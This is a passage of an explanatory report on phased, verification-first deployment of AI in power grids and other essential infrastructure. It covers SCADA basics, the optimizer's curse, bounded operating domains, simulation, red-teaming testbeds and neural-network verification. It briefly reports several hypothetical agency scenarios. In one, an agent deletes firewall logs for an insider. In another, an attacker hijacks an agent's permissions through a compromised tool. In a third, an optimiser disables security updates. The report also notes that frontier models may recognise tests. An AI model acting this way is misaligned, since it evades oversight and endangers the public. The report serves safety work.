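# Phased deployment of AI in essential infrastructure: verification first, bounded domains, and the conditions for expansion

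## What does it mean to bring an AI system into essential infrastructure in phases?

Essential infrastructure consists of the systems whose failure quickly endangers life or basic welfare, such as electricity, water, emergency services, and the supply of food and medicines. In a phased deployment of artificial intelligence (AI) in these systems, the operator first checks the AI system, then gives it a little authority in a small part of the service, and extends that authority only as the evidence and the surrounding equipment allow. If the evidence turns bad, the operator takes authority back. The approach can apply both to a program that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand and to one that reroutes shipments of medicine on its own.

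Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology (OT), which means the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and move physical equipment. A fault in OT can open a valve or cut the power to a hospital, whereas a fault in the office IT that handles e-mail and invoices may corrupt a record.

### From a sensor to the control room

An electrical substation shows how OT fits together. Here a power company steps the voltage down and divides the supply among feeders, the lines that run out to neighbourhoods. According to the trade magazine Electricity Today, sensors on the switchgear measure current, voltage and power, and detect whether each switch is open or closed. Protective relays use such measurements. If a tree falls on the line and the current jumps, the relay opens a circuit breaker and disconnects the feeder. The 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards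 institute, notes that devices of this type usually carry local programming and can act without instructions from the control centre. Some control loops complete a cycle in milliseconds, far too fast for a person to keep up with.

The substation's data also go to a remote terminal unit (RTU), a controller that gathers readings from the site. A central server polls the RTU for new readings at fixed intervals; NIST gives five seconds and sixty seconds as examples. The server is part of the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which lets a few people in a control room watch and operate equipment across a whole region. An operator sees the feeder's state on a screen and can send a command back along the same path. In newer digital substations, according to the engineering site EEPower, the relays instead share a local network, and a gateway exports their data to the control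 centre.

Operators mostly control equipment indirectly. They choose a set point, a target value such as a voltage, and a controller keeps the equipment near it. Often one controller supplies the set point for another. An AI system can therefore move a breaker or a valve without being connected to it, by supplying a set point that a conventional controller follows.

A failure in this chain can spread widely. NIST describes a power company that loses the microwave link its SCADA system depends on. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit may go offline and a transmission substation may lose power. The resulting imbalance can black out a wide area, cutting power to water treatment plants, refineries and pipelines. The sequence starts with a loss of information, and no generator has to break for it to happen.

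### Where AI sits today

Engineers often sort such equipment with the Purdue model, a 1990s scheme that ranks a plant's devices and computers by their distance from the physical process. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, joined seven partner bodies in issuing guidance on AI in OT, which gives examples of AI at each level of the model.

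| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, breakers, valves | Supplies data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers, including RTUs | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or help hold a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens for one process or line | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and archives of plant data | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
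| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and agents for office workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data; threat detection |

The agencies place predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. These examples are illustrative and mix established uses with potential ones, so the table does not show how common each use is. Figures on actual use are hard to find. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) reports that organisations are increasingly integrating AI into OT. CISA (2026) makes a similar statement about AI agents in "mission-critical environments", but neither agency gives a count.

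A high Purdue level also does not guarantee safety. The levels indicate how far a system is from machinery, but in some services harm can occur without involving machinery. For example, a purchasing system that cancels a hospital's insulin order can harm patients even though it sits on a business network, several levels above any physical equipment.

### Four kinds of system, and what each can break

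"AI" covers very different software here, and the risks depend mainly on what happens to the output.

Forecasting models predict a quantity or an event, such as demand at six o'clock, the path of a flood, or the failure of a generator. They don't control equipment themselves, so they cause harm through those who rely on their predictions. CISA and ASD's ACSC give a hypothetical example of a model meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and warn that staff could replace good equipment too early. False alarms can also cause needless shutdowns and distract operators. When failures are rare, false alarms are a bigger problem than a model's headline accuracy suggests. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 generators will fail in the next month, and that a model flags nine of them along with 5% of the healthy ones. Staff then receive about 59 alarms, of which nine are real. Forecasting models are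 also prone to drift, which is a loss of accuracy when live conditions move away from the training data. A change to the production process can cause it.

An optimiser goes further and picks the action. It might schedule a water utility's pumps to minimise the electricity bill, and it will tend to sacrifice whatever its designers left out of the goal. If power is cheaper at night, the lowest bill may mean running the tanks nearly dry by evening, which could leave too little water to fight a fire. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with CISA, the NSA and three other national agencies, gives an example of the same failure, in which a system told to maximise uptime disables security updates because they require reboots.

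The main hazard with language models is that they can produce plausible falsehoods. They usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. A model that summarises alarms or retrieves a repair procedure can invent a reading or a step, and an operator who acts on it may damage equipment or create unsafe conditions. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, which is unusually firm wording for a document made up mostly of recommendations.

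An agent combines a model, often a language model, with tools and permissions, and pursues a goal through a series of steps without a person directing each one. The damage it can do therefore depends on its permissions. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, a company lets an agent install software patches and gives it write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. In another, a purchasing agent has broad access to finance and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access and approves payments under its name, so the audit trail looks legitimate. The agencies invented both scenarios as warnings, and their guidance deals with agents in IT environments more than with plant control. Even so, they advise organisations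 to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

Real products combine these types. A grid operator might feed a demand forecast into an optimiser and have a language model explain the result to staff. Assessing only the forecast would then miss most of what could go wrong.

### Verification, optimisation and fallback

Verification means showing, by proof, test or observation, that a system stays within stated limits under stated conditions. Optimisation means letting a system choose actions to improve a measured goal such as cost, speed or energy use. The two are easy to confuse because a vendor may report both as "performance" in the results of a trial.

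In the substation example, an AI system might set the voltage on the feeders. Optimisation means searching for the settings that waste the least energy in the lines. Verification means showing that, for any demand and weather within a stated range, the system never outputs a voltage setting outside the legal band. Software that cuts losses by 3% over a year could still breach the limit on one hot evening, and the annual average would not reveal it. Software that copied the existing controller might pass every check without saving any energy.

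Verification methods differ in what they cover. A proof covers every case within a mathematical model of the equipment, but is only as reliable as the model. Tests cover the cases someone thought to try. Observation covers what happened while people were watching, which may not include a rare storm.

All three need the "stated conditions" written down as an operating domain, which is the set of places, conditions, equipment and actions within which a system may work. For the voltage system, the domain might be two named feeders, with demand below a given level, all sensors reporting, and changes limited to one step at a time. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), NIST's plan for a guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, uses a similar idea when it proposes plant-monitoring systems that watch for changes outside their "verified regions of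 validity". This monitoring is necessary because a system can end up outside its domain without anyone deciding to move it. If enough households on a feeder install solar panels, the voltage behaves differently, and last year's verification no longer describes the network.

A fallback is the conventional automation or manual procedure that runs the service once the operator withdraws the AI system. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to provide one for any process that uses AI, and to set performance and safety thresholds below which control returns to it. NIST describes a similar sequence for OT in general, from full automation to an emergency mode with less automation and more work for operators, and then to manual operation.

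Manual operation, the last fallback, may be less dependable than it looks on paper. The OT Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). This is a self-assessment reported third-hand, and many AI systems would hand over to ordinary automation well before manual operation was needed. Still, 48 hours is far shorter than the weeks or months for which CISA has asked operators to prepare to run safely in isolation from outside networks during a cyber-attack. CISA also wants them to rehearse manual operation in case isolation fails, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make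 Plans to Remain Operational*. A company that adds AI without rehearsing its fallback is less prepared for a failure than its plans assume.

### Authority and operating domain

A deployment can expand in authority, in operating domain, or in both. Authority is what the system may do with its decisions, and it ranges from only having them recorded, to recommending actions for a person to approve, to carrying actions out automatically within fixed limits. The operating domain covers where and in what conditions the system may do this, and which actions are permitted.

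Suppose the voltage system has spent a year recommending settings for two feeders, with an operator accepting or rejecting each one. If the company then lets the system apply its settings directly on those feeders, it moves along the authority axis. The equipment and the weather are familiar, but no operator rejects bad settings before they take effect. If the company instead keeps operator approval and extends the system to forty feeders, including long rural lines with a lot of solar power, it moves along the domain axis. The operator still checks each recommendation, but the system now meets conditions it has never handled, and the operator has twenty times as many feeders to oversee.

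The year's record does not fully support either move, because it contains little about what the system would have done without approval and little about rural lines. If a company makes both moves in the same week, it will also struggle to explain any trouble that follows, since the cause could be the missing approval or the unfamiliar feeders. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly recommend phased deployment, with "progressively increasing access and autonomy" and continuous evaluation to decide when to widen a system's scope and when to roll it back. They do not say how much evidence each step requires, which is harder to decide.

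### Older practice and the rival policies

Engineers have long worked in stages. They commission a power plant by testing its components separately, then running the whole plant at part load before handing it over for full service. Software companies release a new version to a small share of users and restore the old one if errors rise. Rollback works less well for infrastructure, because restoring the old software does not refill a drained tank or undo a blackout.

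An operator has two simpler alternatives to phased deployment. The first is to deploy the system everywhere at once, with full authority. This brings the benefits sooner and spares staff years of running old and new arrangements side by side. If the system already works well, each month of delay loses money and, in an emergency service, perhaps lives. The second is not to deploy AI at all, which will be right for some functions. Conventional automation has a long record and known faults, and CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to consider whether an established technology meets the need before they turn to AI.

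An operator who fully deploys an AI system at once assumes that checks made beforehand are enough, while one who refuses to deploy it at all assumes that no practicable evidence could be enough. Phasing avoids both assumptions only if each phase produces evidence that bears on the next decision, which it may not do. Each new phase differs from the previous one by design, so some of what matters about it is always untested when the operator has to decide whether to begin it. The operator therefore needs to ask what each phase proves and what it leaves unproved.

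## Why verify before optimising, and which domains should come first?

One reason to check an AI system before letting it optimise, rather than while it runs, is that optimisers make their gains partly by using up safety margin. They also tend to pick options whose value their own models overstate. Even competently built software can fail in these ways, and some of the failures can't be repaired.

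### How an optimiser uses up margin

Power grids carry spare capacity on purpose. Under the N-1 rule, if a grid loses any one component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, the remaining elements must cope "without violating operational security limits", as the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary* puts it. If a fault leaves the grid without that protection, the operator must restore it as soon as reasonably practicable. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) also requires high-voltage grid operators to analyse possible losses at least once every 15 minutes.

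Suppose that two lines bring power into a city and that each can carry 1,000 MW. The N-1 rule limits their total flow to 1,000 MW, so that either line can carry all of it if the other trips. On an ordinary day, half the capacity looks idle. If the imported power is €20 per MWh cheaper than the city's own, an optimiser that raised the flow to 1,400 MW would save about €192,000 a day. Nothing would go wrong until one line tripped and the other had to carry all 1,400 MW. The remaining line's protection would then disconnect it, and the city would lose both lines.

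Designers can prevent this crude version of the problem by writing the N-1 rule into the optimiser as a constraint. But the cheapest permitted plan usually lies on the limit, so the software will schedule 1,000 MW day after day where a cautious operator might have stopped at 850. The unused 150 MW covered whatever the model left out, such as a line that carries less than its rating on a hot, windless day. That margin is lost without anyone deciding to give it up, and a monthly report of savings won't show the loss.

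### The optimizer's curse

An optimiser compares estimates because it has no access to the true values. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that choosing the option with the highest estimate, and taking that estimate at face value, leads to disappointment on average. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. With 30 such options it rises to about 2, and a grid dispatcher may compare thousands of plans.

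The effect doesn't depend on the options being equal. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which on average equals that option's true value. The chosen option's true value can't be higher than that. Therefore:

average estimate of the chosen option ≥ best true value ≥ average true value of the chosen option

The gap is positive whenever errors can change the choice. It narrows as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported, because its simulation contained an error that Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. When the true values are separated by one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54, compared with the 0.22 originally reported. The chooser still picks the best option 73% of the time, so an optimiser can choose well and still overestimate the value of its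 choice.

A model of a power grid may get a safety margin wrong. A plan can look cheapest because the model has underestimated the load on one line, and a search through thousands of plans will tend to find such plans. The model's errors are usually largest for unusual combinations of flows, where data are sparse, so the search tends to favour plans that produce them. High accuracy on past days is only limited reassurance, because operators mostly avoided those combinations.

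One statistical remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards what is typical for options of its kind. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) recounts that Smith and Winkler used it, as did a similar paper a year later. If the true differences between plans are about as large as the model's errors, a plan that appears to save 10% more than the typical plan should be expected to save about 5% more. The adjustment makes the forecast of savings more accurate, but it leaves the ranking unchanged when the errors are equally large for every plan. It also requires an estimate of the model's error for plans that nobody has run. To protect the line, the operator needs a way to check its loading without relying on the optimiser's model, and needs it before the search begins.

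### What a very large loss does to the arithmetic

If an AI dispatcher saved a region €200,000 a day and a blackout cost €1 billion, the dispatcher would have to cause fewer than one additional blackout every 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, for the savings to cover the losses. To be confident of that rate, an operator would need to observe the system for even longer without a failure. A bounded version that saved only €2,000 a day but limited the loss from any failure to €1 million would break even at one failure every 500 days.

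| Version (hypothetical) | Saving per day | Loss per failure | Break-even rate | Net result per day at one failure in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full authority | €200,000 | €1 billion | One in 5,000 days | −€800,000 |
| Saving and loss both cut to 1% | €2,000 | €10 million | One in 5,000 days | −€8,000 |
| Bounded | €2,000 | €1 million | One in 500 days | +€1,000 |

The middle row shows that a small pilot isn't automatically safe. If the loss shrinks only in proportion to the saving, the break-even rate doesn't change. The bounded version does better because its saving falls by a factor of 100 while its loss falls by a factor of 1,000. Some pilots are worse than the middle row. If an AI system saves €2,000 a day running one district, but a fault there can still black out the whole region, the break-even rate is one failure in 500,000 days.

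Bounding the AI's authority also changes the operator's main verification task from showing that failures are extremely rare to showing that the limits hold. Engineers can test the limits by deliberately sending bad commands to the equipment that enforces them. The €1 million cap still depends on that equipment working as claimed, and if it doesn't, the first row applies again.

Dividing losses by savings also assumes that later savings can make up for a blackout, which is wrong when people die or equipment takes years to replace. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how fast an economy of many sectors should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of the chance of one. In the model, the best path therefore starts with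 the sectors where potential damage is lowest and speeds up later. If damage grows with the technology's power, a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption.

That model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they deploy, which biases it towards waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm comes to light only through use, and that wider use reveals it sooner. An example with illustrative numbers in his two-period model shows how much then depends on reversibility. In this example, full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 3. The chance of harm is 35%, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Full use in the first period then has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05, a small loss.

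If the operator can withdraw the technology, full use is still the best choice, worth about 0.54 over both periods, because it reveals whether the technology is harmful before the second period begins. If withdrawal is impossible, immediate full use is worth about −0.10. The best choice is then to start at roughly 46% of full scale and expand if no harm appears, which is worth about 0.09. Irreversibility alone reduces the best starting scale in this example, but it doesn't justify staying out.

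### What makes a good first domain

A first domain should therefore be one where losses are capped and the operator can reverse them. The cap holds only if the task is weakly coupled to the rest of the service, so that faults don't spread. Good data keep the model's errors small and weaken the optimizer's curse. Fast feedback lets the operator find a bad decision before the system has repeated it many times. If staff have rehearsed a working fallback, a failure only interrupts the service.

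Decisions are also coupled over time, as when an optimiser runs down the water tanks before a fire. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) lists this dependence between successive decisions as one of six dimensions for describing how much an autonomous system may do. Others include the scope of its actions, its power to commit the organisation, and the arrangements for overriding it. The paper argues that greater autonomy needs tighter structure, because rare conditions can account for most of the social cost and average performance reveals little about them.

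The criteria can conflict. Feedback is fastest in automatic control loops, where nobody has time to intervene. Long-range planning allows months for review, but the operator may not learn for years whether the plan was good. Choosing a first domain therefore takes judgement, and a task that does well on four criteria can still be a poor choice if it fails the fifth and the potential loss is unlimited.

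Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has built a similar sorting scheme for electric utilities. The *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) rates each use of AI by the consequence of failure, from low to highest, and by readiness. "Ready Now" covers products that utilities already use widely, "Emerging" covers pilots and early deployments, and "Future State" covers research. Predictive maintenance is rated Ready Now and low-consequence, because engineers have weeks to review each recommendation and ordinary inspections continue. Forecasting of demand and generation is also Ready Now, but of moderate consequence. Automatic adjustment of the grid's protection settings is rated Future State and highest-consequence, since it could cause cascading failures before anyone had time to intervene. The workbook's reasons for its ratings (time for human review,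 other layers of defence, how far a fault can spread) overlap heavily with the criteria above.

Readiness mainly reflects how widely utilities use a technology, so it is a weaker guide than it sounds. For example, the catalogue lists software that dispatches solar panels, batteries and car chargers across many feeders as "Ready Now", but this software is also high-consequence. The laboratory separately surveyed AI features in grid software, and warns on the survey's page, *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, that vendors may overstate their products and that it has not tested their claims.

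Cognito's numerical score also has a flaw. Staff rate a planned system from 0 to 5 in nine categories and add up the ratings, and a total of 15 or less counts as low risk. A system with the worst possible rating for loss of service, length of outage and safety, and zero for everything else, would total exactly 15 and so count as low risk. Jones and colleagues do ask for a detailed analysis of failures alongside the score, but a utility would be wise not to classify any system rated 5 for safety as low risk, whatever its total.

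These criteria don't identify one sector to start with, because systems within the same sector can differ widely. In energy coordination, a system that schedules one battery can cause only small losses, and its results are known the next morning. A system that dispatches power across a whole region is more like the first row of the table above.

Disaster response also includes both good and poor first tasks. Software that sorts aerial photographs of damaged buildings can help survey crews decide where to look first, and crews correct its mistakes when they arrive. The operator would still need to send some crews to other areas at random, or a damaged village that the software missed could go unsurveyed. Letting a system cut power automatically to prevent wildfires is a poor first task. Jones and colleagues give wildfire prediction a high consequence rating because a missed fire can kill and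 a needless shutdown can harm people who depend on medical equipment.

When AI manages essential goods, the harm an error can do depends largely on how much spare stock there is. If a system proposes bandage orders for a hospital that holds six weeks' supply, a weekly count would expose a bad order and a buyer could correct it. The same software might also ration a scarce antibiotic among twenty hospitals, with no spare stock to absorb an error, and a patient who goes without the drug may not recover. An assessment of the software alone would miss this difference.

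### A sample operating domain

An operator might write down the limits for a first task in energy coordination as follows. The system, the battery and the figures are hypothetical.

| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Task | Charge and discharge one 10 MW, 20 MWh battery to reduce the cost of the evening peak |
| Place | One substation; every hospital and water plant it supplies has its own backup power |
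| Access | The battery's power set point only; no access to breakers, relays or other equipment |
| Permitted actions | Between 8 MW of charging and 8 MW of discharging; changes of no more than 1 MW per minute; stored energy always between 30% and 90% |
| Conditions | Grid in its normal state; no storm warning; air temperature from −5 to 35°C; every meter reading less than ten seconds old |
| Enforcement | A separate conventional controller, with fixed limits that the AI system cannot change |
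| Fallback | A fixed daily timetable, which takes over within one minute if any condition fails or an operator presses a switch |
| Expiry | Six months, or any change to the software, the battery or the feeder |

Most of these limits cost money. A battery that could use its full range would trade 20 MWh a day, but this one trades 12. If the price difference between night and evening is €100 per MWh, the reserve costs about €800 a day. Writing the limit down makes this cost visible, and the operator can later decide on evidence whether to keep the reserve.

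The "normal state" condition makes use of the AI system depend on the state of the wider grid. Under the European rules, a grid enters an "alert state" if, among other triggers, its reserve capacity falls by more than 20% for over 30 minutes and the operator cannot make up the loss. The European Commission wrote that definition for transmission operators, but a local company can withdraw its AI system when they declare an alert state. The limits in the table also cover only one battery. A thousand batteries running the same software could swing by 8,000 MW together, and these limits would not prevent it.

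### Does waiting cost more than it saves?

The best-known argument against this kind of caution comes from *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017). It compares selling driverless cars in the United States once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting never reduced deaths in the long run, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

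RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), the research institute's own account, describes one pair of the 500 scenarios. Cars that arrive in 2020 and are 10% safer save 1.1 million lives by 2070. Nearly perfect cars that arrive in 2040 save 580,000. Early cars gain their advantage from time on the road and from what their makers learn there. (Kalra's husband ran a company developing driverless vehicles at the time; RAND disclosed this and denied that it had any influence on the work.)

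The objection is reasonable for services that work badly today. If a district has no flood warnings at all, an imperfect forecast that officials treat as advice could save lives this season, and people could die while it goes through years of trials. But where conventional automation already keeps a grid running, the loss from waiting is mostly financial.

The study also assumes a car already known to be 10% safer. The researchers acknowledged that no accepted method existed for establishing this, and an infrastructure operator faces that problem first. Car crashes are also frequent and mostly independent of one another, so a growing fleet soon produces statistics. Major blackouts are too rare for that, and a single one can outweigh years of savings.

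Kalra thought the right policy probably lay between the two, because public anger over one early crash could halt the whole industry. Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, has since expanded one city at a time. According to company figures reported by IIHS, the US insurers' road-safety institute, its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Operators can therefore gather experience quickly in a staged rollout. But rare faults still came to light late. Dai and colleagues recount that in December 2025 a US regulator disclosed a Waymo recall over software that could let cars pass stopped school buses.

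Whether delay pays depends on what the operator learns in the meantime. Suppose the operator of the hypothetical dispatcher, which has full authority and ten years to run, thinks there is a 90% chance that it causes one blackout in 10,000 days, which would make it profitable, and a 10% chance that it causes one in 1,000 days. If the operator deploys it now and withdraws it after the first blackout, the expected gain is about €197 million. If the operator first spends a year on checks that reliably tell the two cases apart, the expected gain is about €296 million, even after losing a year of savings. If the checks reveal nothing, the expected gain is about €175 million, less than from deploying now.

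An operator can also learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator and a firm in this setting, where the firm may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. It proves that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on growth that changes as evidence arrives, gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences the model allows it. The proof assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down, which fits some infrastructure better than it fits a battery that can be switched off. The paper doesn't give a speed limit for any particular grid or hospital.

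Running AI on one battery for a year would reveal little about how an AI dispatcher for a whole region behaves when a major line fails. To justify delaying the regional system, the owner needs tests that reproduce that kind of failure and whose results could change the decision.

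## What can be checked before the system touches live equipment?

Before connecting an AI system to live equipment, an operator can run it on old records, try it in a simulation, connect real controllers to that simulation, have people attack it and, for some systems, prove mathematically that it stays within a limit. In roughly that order, these methods support stronger claims, from the system would have worked last year to it can never exceed a given value. The earlier methods are still needed alongside the later ones, because a proof about a model of the grid doesn't show whether the model is accurate.

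### Back-testing on records

Back-testing means running a system on past data and comparing its output with what happened. To test a demand forecaster, an engineer might train it on data up to the end of 2024, then have it forecast each day of 2025 using only the information available the day before. It is easy to include later information by accident. For example, if the test uses the temperatures recorded that day instead of the previous day's weather forecast, the model will look more accurate than it will be in service.

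Testing against historical records suits forecasts of common events, but rare events leave too few cases to judge a model by. Twenty years of hourly river levels come to about 175,000 readings, yet they may include only three serious floods. A model with a 50% chance of catching any one flood would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three.

Back-testing is weakest for software that chooses actions. If a voltage optimiser would have chosen a different setting from the operators, the record shows only what followed from the operators' setting. An engineer can count how often the software agreed with the operators, but a company buys an optimiser for the cases where it disagrees. To score those cases, the engineer needs a model of the grid to calculate what would have happened.

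### Simulation and digital twins

Engineers can first test the system on a simulator, which models the equipment. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular installation, such as a grid or water network, updated with live measurements so that tests can start from the installation's actual state. Engineers can simulate a line tripping on the hottest day of the year a thousand times without cutting off anyone's power. Grid-control competitions have programs run simulated networks for the same reason.

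How much detail a simulation includes determines which faults it can reveal. Shamseldein (2026), in *Grid-Mind*, describes an AI agent that studies whether a new power plant or large load can safely connect to a grid, using up to four kinds of calculation:

- A steady-state calculation finds the voltages and line loadings once the grid has settled.
- An N-1 calculation repeats this with individual pieces of equipment out of service.
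- A transient simulation applies a short circuit for 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and follows the generators for ten seconds to see whether they stay in step.
- A final check compares the grid's strength at the connection point with the size of the new equipment, if that equipment connects through power electronics, as solar panels and batteries do.

The steady-state calculation assumes that the grid settles, so a proposed connection can pass it and still fail the transient simulation, which tests that assumption. Even the more detailed stages in Grid-Mind are only screening checks, and Shamseldein doesn't offer them as a replacement for the dynamic studies that utilities require.

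Errors in the simulator are more dangerous when the system under test is an optimiser, because it tends to choose plans that those errors make look better than they are (the optimiser's curse). One defence is to run the chosen plans in a second simulator built by a different team. Another is to change the uncertain quantities, for example by cutting each line's capacity by 10%, and reject plans that work only at the original values. Neither helps with a fault that nobody has modelled, such as a mislabelled switch.

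### Hardware in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect a real controller to a simulator that runs in real time. The simulator sends the controller the signals it would receive from the grid and reacts to its commands as the grid would.

For the sample battery in the previous section, engineers can wire a simulated battery to the separate controller that enforces the limits. They can then order a 9 MW discharge, freeze a meter and cut the communication link, checking that the 8 MW cap holds and that the fixed timetable takes over within a minute. They may also find faults that a pure simulation would hide, such as an AI system that sends its set point in kilowatts to a controller that expects megawatts.

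The test can't reveal errors in the simulated battery. Simulating a year also takes a year, so engineers have to pick short scenarios and may pick the wrong ones.

### Adversarial testing and the new testbeds

If a system fails in one in a million of the conditions it could meet, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of finding the fault. Attackers and adversarial testers instead search for inputs that make the system fail. Changing a single pixel can make an image classifier label a green traffic light as red. The equivalent on a grid would be a slightly altered meter reading that changes a classifier's answer from "unsafe" to "safe".

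CISA's *AI Red Teaming* defines red teaming as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security, and treats it as part of a wider programme of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. CISA also urges evaluators to build on more than four decades of lessons from software security.

The US government has begun to provide shared testing facilities for the energy sector. In April, CESER (2026), the energy department's cybersecurity office, launched Mjölnir with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It lets utilities and vendors upload a model and attack it. It measures how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to leak sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an intruder has compromised it. Because every model can go through the same attacks, a utility can measure how much more robust one product is than another.

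A fixed set of attacks is less informative for language models, because their behaviour also depends on their instructions, tools and environment. In July, CESER (2026) therefore announced Stormbreaker, an extension of Mjölnir for language models and agents. Users can measure the effect of changing one component, such as the prompt, while holding the rest constant. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. A utility might find that an agent can handle five simultaneous alarms but not forty, and use that result to set the limit of the operating domain. However, some frontier models can recognise tests, so their good behaviour on a testbed is weaker evidence of how they will behave in service.

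STAISYS (Scaled Testing for AI Systems), at Sandia National Laboratories, places AI systems inside emulated energy systems and simulates attacks on them. According to the lab's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, the team will develop realistic threat models and run large-scale experiments, using statistics to estimate how much damage each type of attack does and how uncertain the estimate is. This would fill a gap, since one successful attack in a demonstration gives little idea of how often that attack would succeed.

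None of the three projects' announcements includes test results for any AI model. ExecutiveGov reports 95% accuracy from the same federal research programme, but that figure is for C2E2, a Sandia tool that detects and locates cyber threats, and did not come from a testbed. So far the testbeds have shown what utilities will be able to measure, but they offer no evidence that any particular product is safe. Even if a model were reported to have passed, that would mean only that certain attackers had failed to break it in the time they had.

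### Proving a limit for every input

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that every input in a stated set gives an output in a permitted set. Many of the networks that researchers verify consist mainly of ReLUs, units that pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. A tiny network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how a proof works:

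y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x), for x from 0 to 1

Suppose the claim is that y never exceeds 0.5. An engineer could test a thousand values of x without finding a violation, but infinitely many would remain untested. A verifier works with whole ranges instead. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so the first ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1. The second ReLU does too. Their difference is at most 1 − 0, so y ≤ 1.

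That bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. It doesn't disprove the claim either, because y = 1 would require x to be 1 in one ReLU and 0 in the other. At this point the verifier's result is "unknown". Splitting the range at 0.5, where the first ReLU switches on, settles the question:

| Range of x | ReLU(2x − 1) | ReLU(x) | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | y ≤ 0 |
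| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | y ≤ 0.5 |

Every allowed x falls in one of these rows, so y never exceeds 0.5. The bound is still loose, because y equals x − 1 in the upper half, which makes the true maximum over the whole range 0. More splits would bring the bound closer to 0 but would take more computing.

The amount of computation required is the main obstacle to verifying larger networks. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 150 of them has up to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁵. A verifier has to rule out nearly all of these in large groups rather than one by one.

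Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) applied such proofs to power systems in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, to their knowledge for the first time. One of their networks predicts whether a small test grid would stay within its limits if any one of six lines failed. The grid has nine buses, the points where lines, generators and loads meet. The network takes four inputs (the output of two generators, one load and one wind farm) and has three layers of 50 ReLUs. They rewrote it as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which a yes-or-no variable records whether each ReLU is on. A standard solver then finds the smallest change in the inputs that changes the network's answer, so any smaller change provably leaves the answer the same.

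This took 5.5 seconds on average on a laptop. The researchers then set 80% of the network's weights to zero and retrained it, which cut the time to 0.3 seconds and lowered accuracy only from 98.3% to 97.8%. A company that wants a proof would therefore benefit from planning for one when it trains the network.

These proofs show that the network's answer is consistent, but not that it is correct. In a test on 1,500 operating points, the original network classed 322 as safe, but 11 of those were unsafe. A proof that the answer remains "safe" throughout a region around one of those 11 points would be valid but would mislead an operator. To address this, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis calculated the grid's true limits with conventional methods and compared them with the network's answers. They also added the misleading cases they found to the training data, which improved accuracy and robustness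 on the nine-bus grid.

Researchers have more recently verified neural networks that choose generator settings rather than just assess them. Grid operators normally solve a difficult optimisation problem, AC optimal power flow, to find the cheapest settings that respect the limits on voltages, lines and generators. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained networks with three hidden layers to approximate the solutions for four test grids.

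| Buses | Generators | Loads | Neurons per layer, predicting generator settings | Neurons per layer, predicting all voltages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
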